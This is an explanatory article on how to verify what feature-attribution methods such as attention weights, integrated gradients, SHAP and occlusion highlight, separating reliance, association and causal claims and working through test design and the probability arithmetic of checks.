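# Verifying the patterns that attention and attribution methods highlight before acting on them

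## What a highlighted pattern is and what it can show

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, a sentence or a list of gene activities, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a probability. A neural network does this through millions or billions of small calculations, and nobody can tell by looking at them which parts of the input mattered. Explanation methods partly solve this problem by giving each pixel, word, gene or atom a score for its importance to the output. The parts with the highest scores form a highlighted pattern. On an image, the pattern usually appears as a coloured overlay called a saliency map or heatmap.

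Most of these methods began as tools for inspecting models. Scientists have since used them to study nature. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) credit methods that rank or select features with helping to find new genetic markers of disease and equations for physical systems. A doctor can also use the highlight shown with a single prediction to decide whether to trust that prediction. In both settings, it matters what the numbers behind the highlight measure, which differs from method to method.

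### How the methods produce a highlight

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many models of DNA, splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, short runs of DNA letters) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three further lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows into the first token's new representation. In the standard design, which Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, describe for models of DNA, token i gives token j the weight

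$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

Here q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all tokens m. The exponentials make every attention weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token i add up to 1. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results to get the new representation of token i. A transformer runs several attention "heads" in parallel in each of many layers, so an analyst who draws an attention map must choose which heads to show or how to average them. An attention weight measures how much of a token's value one layer mixed in. It doesn't measure what later layers did with the mixture, and researchers dispute whether attention explains outputs at all.

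Gradient methods instead start from the output F and compute its gradient with respect to each input feature x_i, which is the rate at which F changes when x_i changes by a tiny amount. This rate fails as a measure of importance wherever the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

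Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives x an attribution (a score for its contribution to the output) of 1. The attributions of all features always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Someone has to choose the baseline, which for images is often plain black. Any pixel that already has the baseline's value scores zero, however the model uses it, because the factor (x_i − x_i′) is zero. A black region of an X-ray therefore always scores zero against a black baseline, even when the blackness is the finding, as it is when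 air has leaked around a lung. The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since proved uniqueness from four sets of axioms within a defined class of methods.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The players here are the M features of an input:

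$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_R\left[v(S^R\cup\{i\})-v(S^R)\right]$$

R runs over all M! orders in which the features can be added one at a time, S^R is the set of features added before feature i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The formula therefore gives the change in output when feature i is added, averaged over every order. In practice, software estimates this average from a sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version.

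Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the same total, but they can divide it differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values are computed by switching the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and averaging over both orders. The output changes only at the second switch, and each number is second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

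Shapley values are also ambiguous, because they depend on the model's output given only some features, and the model needs all of them to run. The missing features can be filled in with values that are likely given the known ones (the conditional version) or with values drawn without regard to them (the interventional version). In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from an American health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years, and left out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model does use. *The Explanation Game* (2019) similarly shows that SHAP can give substantial credit to a feature irrelevant to the model's function. The phrase "the Shapley value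 of this gene" is therefore incomplete unless the version is specified (*The many Shapley values for model explanation*, 2019).

Occlusion, the most direct approach, covers part of the input, runs the model again, and treats the drop in output as the importance of the covered part. It is a perturbation test, meaning that it changes part of an input and measures how the output changes. The version for DNA, in silico mutagenesis, swaps each letter for each of the three alternatives. Farooq and colleagues consider it the closest of the computational methods to what a biologist means by the effect of a mutation, but the number of runs grows with the length of the sequence. A model that takes 512 letters needs 1,536 extra runs for one input, and a model that takes a million letters needs three million. Occlusion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues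 warn that the score may fall simply because the network was never trained on pictures with a grey square in them.

Sparse autoencoders look inside the network. At a given layer the model holds a list of numbers, h, for each token. Researchers train a second network to rebuild h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx b+\sum_k a_k d_k$$

while forcing nearly all of the weights a_k to zero. Each direction d_k is a candidate "feature" of the model's internal language. To find out what it stands for, a researcher collects inputs on which its weight is high and looks for what they have in common, perhaps the start of a gene. The highlighted pattern is then the set of positions where the feature is active. This route has two weak joints that occlusion lacks: the rebuilt h is only approximate, and the feature's name is a person's reading of examples. Nor does an active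 feature have to matter to the output. Farooq and colleagues mention feature extraction from the Evo family of DNA models as a promising start and call the work early.

None of these methods measures importance directly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between attribution methods to a few choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, and which altered inputs count as its neighbours. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation). The methods may be measuring different things, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that most of them are broken. But someone who sees only one heatmap can't tell what another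 method would have shown.

### Three claims that one highlight can seem to support

Readers may take a highlighted pattern as evidence for three claims at once. The reliance claim is that the model's output depends on the pattern. The association claim is that the pattern is associated with the outcome in new data from the population of interest. The causal claim is that changing the pattern in the world would change the outcome.

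A heatmap can highlight a pattern that helps a model predict a disease but isn't a sign of the disease itself. For example, a hypothetical hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia from 10,000 chest X-rays. Patients who can walk go to a fixed scanner. Staff bring a portable scanner to patients too ill to leave their beds, and it leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. Patients with pneumonia account for 1,200 of the 2,000 portable images but only 800 of the 8,000 fixed-scanner images. The model learns to use the mark, and the heatmap highlights that corner.

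The reliance claim is true, because when an engineer paints over the mark on a portable image and changes nothing else, the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The association claim is also true at this hospital. Pneumonia is six times as common among the marked images as among the unmarked ones, and the difference will be much the same among next month's patients. A rule that used only the mark would reach an AUROC of 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) At another hospital, where every patient gets a portable scan, every image would have the mark, so it would not help distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. The causal claim is false at every hospital, because neither removing the mark nor using the other scanner would change whether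 a patient has pneumonia.

The word "change" causes part of the confusion. Painting over the mark is a real intervention, but it affects the model's output, while the causal claim is about intervening on the patient. The "interventional" Shapley values of the previous section also involve interventions only on the model's input, so their name can mislead readers into interpreting them as causal claims about the patient. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that interpreting these causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state.

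In other cases, too, one of these claims is true while another is false. In the survey data, body mass index was associated with the features that predicted death, but the model could not rely on it. A gene can also cause a disease without being highlighted, if the model uses a neighbouring gene that rises and falls with it and either gene is enough for the prediction.

Only the reliance claim is about the model, and it is the one a good explanation can settle. The standard for such an explanation is faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the invented hospital, a heatmap that highlights the corner of the image is faithful even though it looks absurd. One that highlighted the lung would be more dangerous, because it would look medically sound but be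 wrong about the model.

Developers have nonetheless used plausibility to test their methods. The 2017 SHAP paper reports better agreement with human intuition in user studies as one of its results. Another common test draws a box around the object in a photograph and computes how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a model may legitimately use what lies outside the box. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf, and the test would give a lower score to a method that correctly reported this. They add that none of the empirical tests they could think of showed whether a strange result came from the altered input, a faulty model or a faulty explanation method. They therefore turned to axioms, though a method can satisfy axioms without answering any question its users have.

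Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an extremely accurate model may not describe the world. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inquiry. Auditing means asking, for instance, how a particular climate model's temperature forecast depends on carbon dioxide emissions, whereas scientific inquiry means asking how the planet's temperature depends on them. An explanation of one model answers the auditing question, and the answer may differ between models with nearly equal accuracy. In one simulation, the researchers generated outcomes from only the first of three features and made the second track the first closely. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples of the data consistently understated the first feature's importance.

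Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, go further and argue that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness would close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with the world's outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither measures how the world produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin describe two models that both match the phenomenon on every input, though only one works the way the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly accurate and a faithful explanation exists for each, so a scientist cannot use those two scores to tell which model she has. Similarly, if one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one and another computes n(n + 1)/2, nobody can tell them apart from their answers alone.

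The argument is strongest for claims about mechanism. It is weaker against the simpler claim that changing a feature would change the outcome, because a model that matched the world under every possible intervention would get that right regardless of its internal workings. But models seldom meet this condition, because training data mostly record what happened, not what would have happened if someone had intervened. Oh and Jin accept highlights as candidate hypotheses, provided that something from outside the model, such as prior theory or an experiment, supports them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) takes the same view of mechanisms that researchers find inside networks, treating them primarily as a source of hypotheses about the outside world.

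A highlight from an accurate model can change how likely a feature is to be a real cause and shorten the list of things to test, so Farooq and colleagues seem to go a little too far when they say that an attribution, however faithful, is no evidence about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Ranking genes by either version of the Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than a random order would. The simulation favoured the method, however, because the true causes were all among the measured genes, their effects simply added up, and the data contained nothing like a scanner mark.

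### Discovery and application

A highlighted pattern can be used for discovery or to check a prediction, and the use determines which claim about the pattern has to be true. A biologist who trains a model to predict drug response from gene activity may never use its predictions, because she wants the list of genes. Discovery of this kind requires at least an association between the genes and drug response, and a causal link if anyone hopes to design a treatment. When the model is instead applied to a patient, the person checking its prediction needs to know what the model relied on in this case, and then whether that is a sound basis for this patient. The distinction between discovery and application doesn't quite match the one between inquiry and auditing, since a biologist also has to audit her model before she can learn anything from it.

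Chen and colleagues tested whether one explanation could serve both application and discovery. For application, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and imagined applicants who want to lower their predicted risk. Each applicant set features to their average values in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional version, because the conditional version had spread credit onto features that the model barely used, and changing those features has little effect on the prediction. For discovery, the conditional version did better. It found more of the 40 true genes in the leukaemia simulation because it spreads credit among genes that vary together. This advantage depended partly on the model, which was a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features. Switching to an elastic net, a linear model that tends to keep correlated features together,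 improved the interventional ranking as well.

Mistakes have different consequences in the two settings, and they affect different people. A false discovery first wastes laboratory time. If nobody catches it there, it enters the literature and other groups build on it. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) consider a researcher who infers properties of tumours from the highlights of an image model, and warn that the treatments this suggests could be useless or even harmful. They compare this to the history of scurvy. James Lind showed by experiment in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but for more than a hundred years nobody knew which substance in them was responsible. The pattern was true and causal, but too coarse to act on reliably. Suppliers boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, and the cure kept failing until chemists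 identified vitamin C.

In practical use, the harm is smaller in scale than in research but comes sooner. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight the lung, as expected, may accept a wrong "no pneumonia" prediction and send a sick person home. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. The doctor may also make the opposite error and reject a correct prediction because the highlight looks odd. No second laboratory will repeat the work before the patient leaves. But the doctor can check the prediction by examining the patient, while a biologist has no comparably quick way to check a list of 200 genes.

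### Where errors enter

Allen and colleagues list reasons why an apparent discovery may not hold up. One is that the model may fit the data badly. For example, if a disease affects people with very low and very high levels of a hormone, a straight-line model may give the hormone a coefficient near zero. Even a faithful report of that coefficient will mislead readers about whether the hormone matters.

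An explanation can also fit the model badly even when the model fits the data well. This risk is clearest with methods such as LIME, which builds a simple model to imitate the complex one near a single input and reports the simple model's coefficients. If the imitation is poor, those coefficients describe only the simple model.

A method may also not suit the question. When several features vary together, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. This doesn't harm prediction, but it is a serious defect for a geneticist who wants to find every gene involved in a disease, because genes often vary together and the ones the Lasso drops may be the ones that matter.

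The last reason is that these methods return a pattern whether or not one exists. A clustering program set to find five groups will produce five groups from pure noise. Feature selection always selects something. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its attributions must add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline's output, so a network that has only memorised its training cases will still yield a heatmap with bright spots. Large data sets make this worse. If a study tests 20,000 genes one by one against an outcome unrelated to any of them, about 1,000 will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

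The standard way to check predictions is to hold back some data and test whether the model still does well on it. Highlights are harder to check this way. A held-back patient comes with a diagnosis to compare with the prediction, but no record states which pixels or genes were truly important, and Allen and colleagues find no agreed measure of an explanation's accuracy. Their list also doesn't cover every problem. In the invented hospital, the model fits its data, the heatmap is faithful, the method suits an auditor's question, and the pattern is not due to noise. The problem is how the hospital decides which patients get which scanner, and the mark is the only trace of that decision in the images.

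## Stating the claim and deciding how much checking it needs

The first step in checking what a heatmap or a ranked list of genes highlights is to write down a statement about it that could turn out to be false. This should happen before further results come in, because a statement written afterward tends to fit them. The statement has to specify the variable, the direction of the effect, the population, which of the three claims is at stake, and what result would refute it.

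### Writing the claim down

Suppose a model predicts from gene activity whether leukaemia patients will respond to a drug, and it highlights a gene called G. Nobody can test the statement "G is important for drug response", because almost any later laboratory finding about G would fit it. This table lists statements that evidence could show to be false.

| Claim | Testable statement | Result that would refute it |
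|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Swapping a patient's G value for a random other patient's shifts the predicted chance of remission by 0.05 or more on average | An average shift clearly below 0.05 |
| Association | Among newly diagnosed adults who take the drug, remission at 90 days is at least 10 percentage points rarer in those with above-median G | A gap clearly smaller than 10 points in new patients, or a gap in the other direction |
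| Causal | Silencing G in leukaemia cells raises the share that the drug kills by at least 10 points | A clearly smaller rise, or a fall, compared with cells that went through the same procedure with G left active |

The thresholds are invented, but a real plan needs real ones, and a rule for unclear results. If the new data are compatible with both a 15-point gap and no gap, the association claim is undecided. *VERITAS* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that tests hypotheses drawn from images, uses a simpler rule. The verdict is yes only if the effect is statistically significant and in the claimed direction. This stops an analyst from counting a significant effect in the wrong direction as a success. But it also turns every non-significant result into a no, so a study too small to detect an effect would count as a refutation.

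*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) gives a more realistic example, a proposed study of intensive care records. Blood creatinine and urine output both reflect how well the kidneys work, but they sometimes disagree. The study would test whether repeated disagreement adds information about which patients will do badly after leaving intensive care. The proposal specifies the population and the period in which outcomes count, compares the new measure with simpler predictors on patients held back from the analysis, and lists rival explanations. A negative result would also be useful, because it would help researchers decide whether more complex models are worth building.

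The variable needs to be defined as carefully as the threshold. A laboratory can measure G in any new patient, but a bright patch on one X-ray becomes a variable only when someone specifies what to look for on the next one. Features found inside a network are even harder to define. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a "feature" may behave more like a direction that happens to correlate with something than like a stable component, in which case nobody can predict what changing it will do.

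The claim also determines what evidence counts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses three questions from Judea Pearl, in ascending order: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence that answers one question doesn't support a claim about the next. The paper's example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a pattern of activity in one layer predicts refusals, that layer carries information about refusal but may not produce it. If altering the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions she tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

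The reliance claim and the causal claim both belong on the middle rung, but intervening on the model's input, as in painting over the scanner mark, supports only the reliance claim.

Some claims can't be meaningfully tested because they are true by construction. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies that combined several kinds of molecular data. In 57 of them, the model predicted tumour types of the kind defined by PAM50, a test that sorts breast tumours by the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 used gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving out the PAM50 genes or close stand-ins for them. If such a model highlights a PAM50 gene, that gene is associated with the tumour type because it helps define the type. Testing new patients would confirm the association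 every time but reveal nothing new about biology. The model can still be useful for reproducing the PAM50 test.

### Fixing the claim before looking

After writing the statement, the researcher must not change it. If G fails when she splits patients at the median, she could try the top quarter, or only the women, or remission at 60 days. Each variant has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even if G is irrelevant. With ten independent variants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real variants overlap, which lowers the figure, but readers of the finished paper usually can't tell how many were tried.

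*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of mechanisms inside small language models, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits these thresholds with some of the project's most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a method for estimating the effect of changing a component, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training. Without a fixed threshold, that result would have been easy to explain away.

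Publicly registering hypotheses helps only with what the registration specifies. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) registered four hypotheses on 2 August 2026, the day before their first session with a participant. They did not specify statistical tests in the registration and chose them after collecting the data, so they label their analyses exploratory. One hypothesis was that an attractive picture can raise trust in a result more than the result deserves. They couldn't evaluate it because they had not independently measured whether any result was correct. Asking beforehand what result would refute the hypothesis would probably have shown that they needed this measurement.

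A fixed claim also has to be tested on data that played no part in producing it. The patients in whom the model found G may show the pattern even if nobody else does, so the researcher has to set the confirmation data aside before she trains the first model. This is difficult in a heavily studied field. Of the 70 breast cancer studies, 62 used the same collection of patients, TCGA-BRCA, and Pilodiya and colleagues identified only eight patient populations across all 70. A researcher can withhold part of TCGA-BRCA from her own model, but she has probably chosen her genes and methods after reading papers about those same patients.

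### What a passed check is worth

Let p be the share of highlights for which the stated claim is true. A check's sensitivity, s, is the share of true ones that pass it, and its specificity, c, is the share of false ones that fail it. The probability that a highlight is true, given that it passed, is

$$P=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

Take p = 0.1, s = 0.8 and c = 0.95. Of 1,000 highlights, 100 are true and 900 are false. The check passes 80 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones, so a highlight that passes has a probability of 80/125, or 0.64, of being true. A second independent check of the same quality passes 64 of the 80 and about two of the 45, so a highlight that passes both checks has a probability of 0.97 of being true. For a highlight that fails the first check, the probability is 0.02.

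The calculation is quicker in odds. Each pass multiplies the odds by s/(1 − c), here 16, so they go from 1:9 to 16:9 and then to 256:9, a probability of 0.97. If one false highlight in five passes the check, instead of one in twenty, the multiplier drops to 4 and reaching 0.97 takes four passes. If a researcher tries ten independent variants and keeps the best, false claims pass 40 per cent of the time. The multiplier is then at most 2.5, and the gene she reports as confirmed has a probability of at most about 0.2 of being a true finding.

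Nobody knows exactly what share of highlights, p, is true. A laboratory with a record of its earlier highlights can estimate p from how many held up, but others have to guess. The guess matters a good deal. If only one highlight in a hundred is true, a highlight that passes one check has a 0.14 probability of being true, and one that passes two has a 0.72 probability.

Each of these numbers applies to a particular claim. Painting over the scanner mark has a high multiplier for the reliance claim but a multiplier close to 1 for the causal claim, because a model can rely on a shortcut (a feature that predicts the outcome only where the model was trained) as heavily as on a real cause. Repeating the test a hundred times would barely change how likely the causal claim is.

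### Why a second attribution method adds little

The figure of 0.97 assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a false highlight that has passed one check is no more likely than other false highlights to pass the next. Getting the same genes from SHAP and then from integrated gradients does not meet this condition. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all approximate the same model in the neighbourhood of an input. They differ in how they define the neighbourhood and how they measure the error of the approximation. If the model has learned to use a scanner mark, all of these methods may highlight it, and those highlights will accurately reflect what the model uses.

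Suppose the second method passes 80 per cent of the false highlights that got past the first, because both methods examine the same model, and 90 per cent of the true ones. Then 72 true and 36 false highlights remain, and the probability that a highlight is true has risen from 0.64 to 0.67.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence even for the reliance claim. Some researchers had defended attention weights as explanations by showing that the weights agreed with a few attribution methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports low agreement between attention and attribution methods on both models and both language tasks it examined, and advises against using agreement as a test. The disagreement between methods noted earlier doesn't settle much either. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces most of it to differences in what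 the methods measure, rather than how well they measure it. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

In the worst case, an attribution method provides no evidence about a claim, so its result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by exactly 1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether the model uses a spurious feature. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. They recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

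For claims about the world, a second check is most useful when it could fail for different reasons than the first. New patients, another measuring instrument or a laboratory experiment are better than another heatmap. But even new patients may not be enough, because if the second hospital also takes its portable scanner to the sickest patients, the scanner's mark will pass the check there too.

### How sure is sure enough

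Acting on a claim brings a gain B if the claim is true and a loss C if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain is PB − (1 − P)C, which is positive when

$$P>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a hospital is considering replacing a proven leukaemia drug with one that blocks G. If G really causes resistance, patients do somewhat better than before. If it doesn't, they lose a treatment that works. If that loss is nine times the gain, switching is worthwhile only when the probability that G causes resistance is above 0.9. Passing one check raises that probability only to 0.64, but passing two independent checks raises it to 0.97. Both checks must test whether G causes resistance, so two successful predictions in new patients would not be enough.

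A biologist deciding whether to silence G in a dish of cells can act on a much lower probability. A wrong guess wastes a week and some reagents. If a confirmed target is worth twenty times that loss, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or just under 0.05. An unchecked highlight with a one in ten chance of being true exceeds that, so she should run the assay. If the chance is one in a hundred, she should do a quick check first, since passing it would raise the probability to 0.14.

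The hospital can use the same figures to decide whether to run a second check. After one pass, the probability is 0.64, and switching drugs now would lose 2.6B on average. If the hospital runs the second check and switches only on a pass, it has a 51 per cent chance of gaining B and a 1.8 per cent chance of losing 9B, for an average gain of 0.35B. The check is worth running if the resources it takes are worth less than that. If a highlight failed the first check, passing the second would raise its probability only to 0.27, which is still far below the bar for switching, so the second check couldn't change the decision.

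B and C are judgments, and the benefit and loss they stand for often fall on different people. The researcher gets the publication if the claim is true, while the patient bears the loss if it is false, so the researcher shouldn't set the ratio of B to C alone.

### How often anyone checks

Of the breast cancer studies that Pilodiya and colleagues reviewed, 59 trained a model to predict known labels. Of these 59, 22 used an explicit attribution or feature-importance method, and 25 reported a plausibility analysis, typically a test of whether the chosen genes cluster in known biological pathways. Two examined the selected biology in an external data set, and one tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful to the model or robust to small changes. The reviewers counted only what the papers reported, so some groups may have done checks they didn't describe, but that is unlikely to explain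 such a wide gap.

The pathway test is the most common check and one of the weakest. Genes that vary together often belong to the same pathway, so a list can pass without containing anything new about the disease. If the test passes 90 per cent of true lists and half of the false ones, a pass raises the probability that a list is true from 0.1 to 0.17. Relating results to biology or clinical features was also the most common check in the review's 11 studies that searched for new patient groups. Eight did this, four tested stability, and three tried to find the groups again in other patients.

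Scientists may be more careful when analysing data than when writing about it. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue use Claude Science, an AI agent made by Anthropic, on their own images for about an hour each. The agent produced cell boundaries, plots and tables rather than attributions, but its users also had to decide whether to accept a pattern that a computer had found. All ten went back to the images. Across ten stages of analysis, they marked inspection as essential in 75 of 100 ratings. Their behaviour was more mixed. The researchers recorded 104 glances, 75 close inspections, 22 returns to the same result, and eight occasions on which a participant went ahead without looking. They did not measure whether the results were correct, so we don't know how often a biologist's glance would catch a wrong result or reject a correct one.

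One participant in that study noticed unusually large cells, said "these are just big cells", and attributed them to the tissue. In a questionnaire afterwards, the participant named large cells as a reason to doubt a result. The agent had chosen a method of drawing cell boundaries that didn't suit the tissue. The participant might have caught this with a refutation criterion written down beforehand. Checking was also slow. The participant got a working view 24 minutes after first failing to open a suitable image viewer.

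Automated research makes findings easier to produce without making them easier to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process themselves, mostly in computing. Twenty released their code, but only nine released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only nine reported any check that their findings were new. Nine systems used their results to choose the next step, but only one of these based the choice on an outside measurement rather than the system's own score. It was a materials-science platform from 2020, before agents built on language models. The criterion is strict, and it excluded a battery-design system that tested its final candidate in a laboratory, because the test came at the end.

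Ding and colleagues warn that some of their labels are rough. A second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the labels for released materials, but on 60 per cent of those for novelty checks and for whether a system disclosed how it selected its results. By the first coder's count, eight of the 24 systems did not disclose how they selected their results, so a reader can't tell whether a success they report came from one attempt or fifty.

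## Testing whether the model relies on the pattern

The reliance claim is the easiest of the three to test, because perturbation tests need only the model, not new patients or a laboratory. The hard part is choosing the alteration and the comparison.

### Removing the highlighted part

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a heatmap marks eight of its words. A researcher deletes those words, runs the model on the rest and gets 0.85. The fall of 0.05 is the highlight's comprehensiveness:

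$$\mathrm{comp}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here s is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, R is the highlighted part, and x^{∖R} is the input without R. A highlight with a higher score counts as more faithful.

When the researcher restores the review and deletes eight words at random, she gets 0.84. This does slightly more damage than deleting the highlighted words, so the 0.05, which looks like modest support on its own, doesn't show that those words matter more than others. Deleting any eight words weakens the review a little, and comprehensiveness counts that loss in the highlight's favour.

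One random draw can be a fluke, so she should try perhaps 99. If 60 lower the probability by at least 0.05, the highlighted words are ordinary. If only one does, they are unusual for this review. A claim about the model in general needs the average over many reviews. The random parts should also resemble the highlighted part in size and shape. Heatmaps tend to mark a connected patch near the middle of an image, and almost any such patch will affect the model's output more than a patch of empty border.

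Many researchers remove features step by step, from the highest score down, and plot the model's output as they go. If the scores are faithful, this curve falls faster than one for random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested 30 sales series picked at random from 174,685 and found that masking inputs in order of attribution degraded the forecasts much faster than masking them in random order. Over five draws of background data, the gap between the curves stayed between 0.216 and 0.263, and chance would produce a gap that large at most about once in 9,000 tries. The result supports the ranking on average but doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked input is correct in any one forecast.

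Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* that step-by-step tests also ignore the size of the scores. A method that gives three words 90, 6 and 4 per cent of the credit does as well as one that gives them 35, 33 and 32 per cent.

### Keeping only the highlighted part

The opposite test deletes everything except the highlight and measures sufficiency:

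$$\mathrm{suff}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

where x^R contains only the highlighted part. Low scores are good here, which is easy to forget. If the eight words alone give 0.88, sufficiency is 0.02, and if eight random words give only 0.55, the highlight holds most of what the model needs. Both measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks by DeYoung and colleagues. The benchmark also includes passages that people marked as evidence, but agreement with those passages measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

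A highlight can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is present, and a heatmap marks x1 on an input that contains both. Deleting x1 doesn't change the output, because x2 is enough, so comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. Keeping only x1 leaves the output at 1, which is a perfect sufficiency score. If the model needs both features, the same highlight passes the comprehensiveness test and fails the sufficiency test.

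Genes that vary together cause the same problem. If the leukaemia model uses gene G and a close neighbour, swapping G's value alone may barely change the prediction, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model ignores G. She should also swap the two together. She can't test every combination, since 20 features have over a million subsets, so she has to choose groups from known correlations or pathways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to score groups, proving that feature-by-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions when the inputs include a single group of correlated features.

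In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with infidelity, the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how the output changes under many alterations of the input. They argue that these conflicts arise because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, not because of measurement error, and that the setting has to determine what is being claimed. American lenders, for example, must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons. The applicant might read these as the factors whose absence would have changed the decision, or as the factors that were enough to justify rejection. Comprehensiveness is closer to the first reading and sufficiency to the second,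 so a written reliance claim should specify which reading is intended.

### When the altered input misleads

Deletion has the same weakness as occlusion, described earlier. A review with eight words missing is unlike the training data, and that alone can change the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness partly by requiring that the model's training covered the kind of alteration used in the test. Blacking out parts of an image to test an ordinary image classifier doesn't meet this requirement. Comparing the results with random deletions helps, because those inputs are also unusual, but blacking out the middle of a bird may produce a more unusual image than blacking out a patch of sky.

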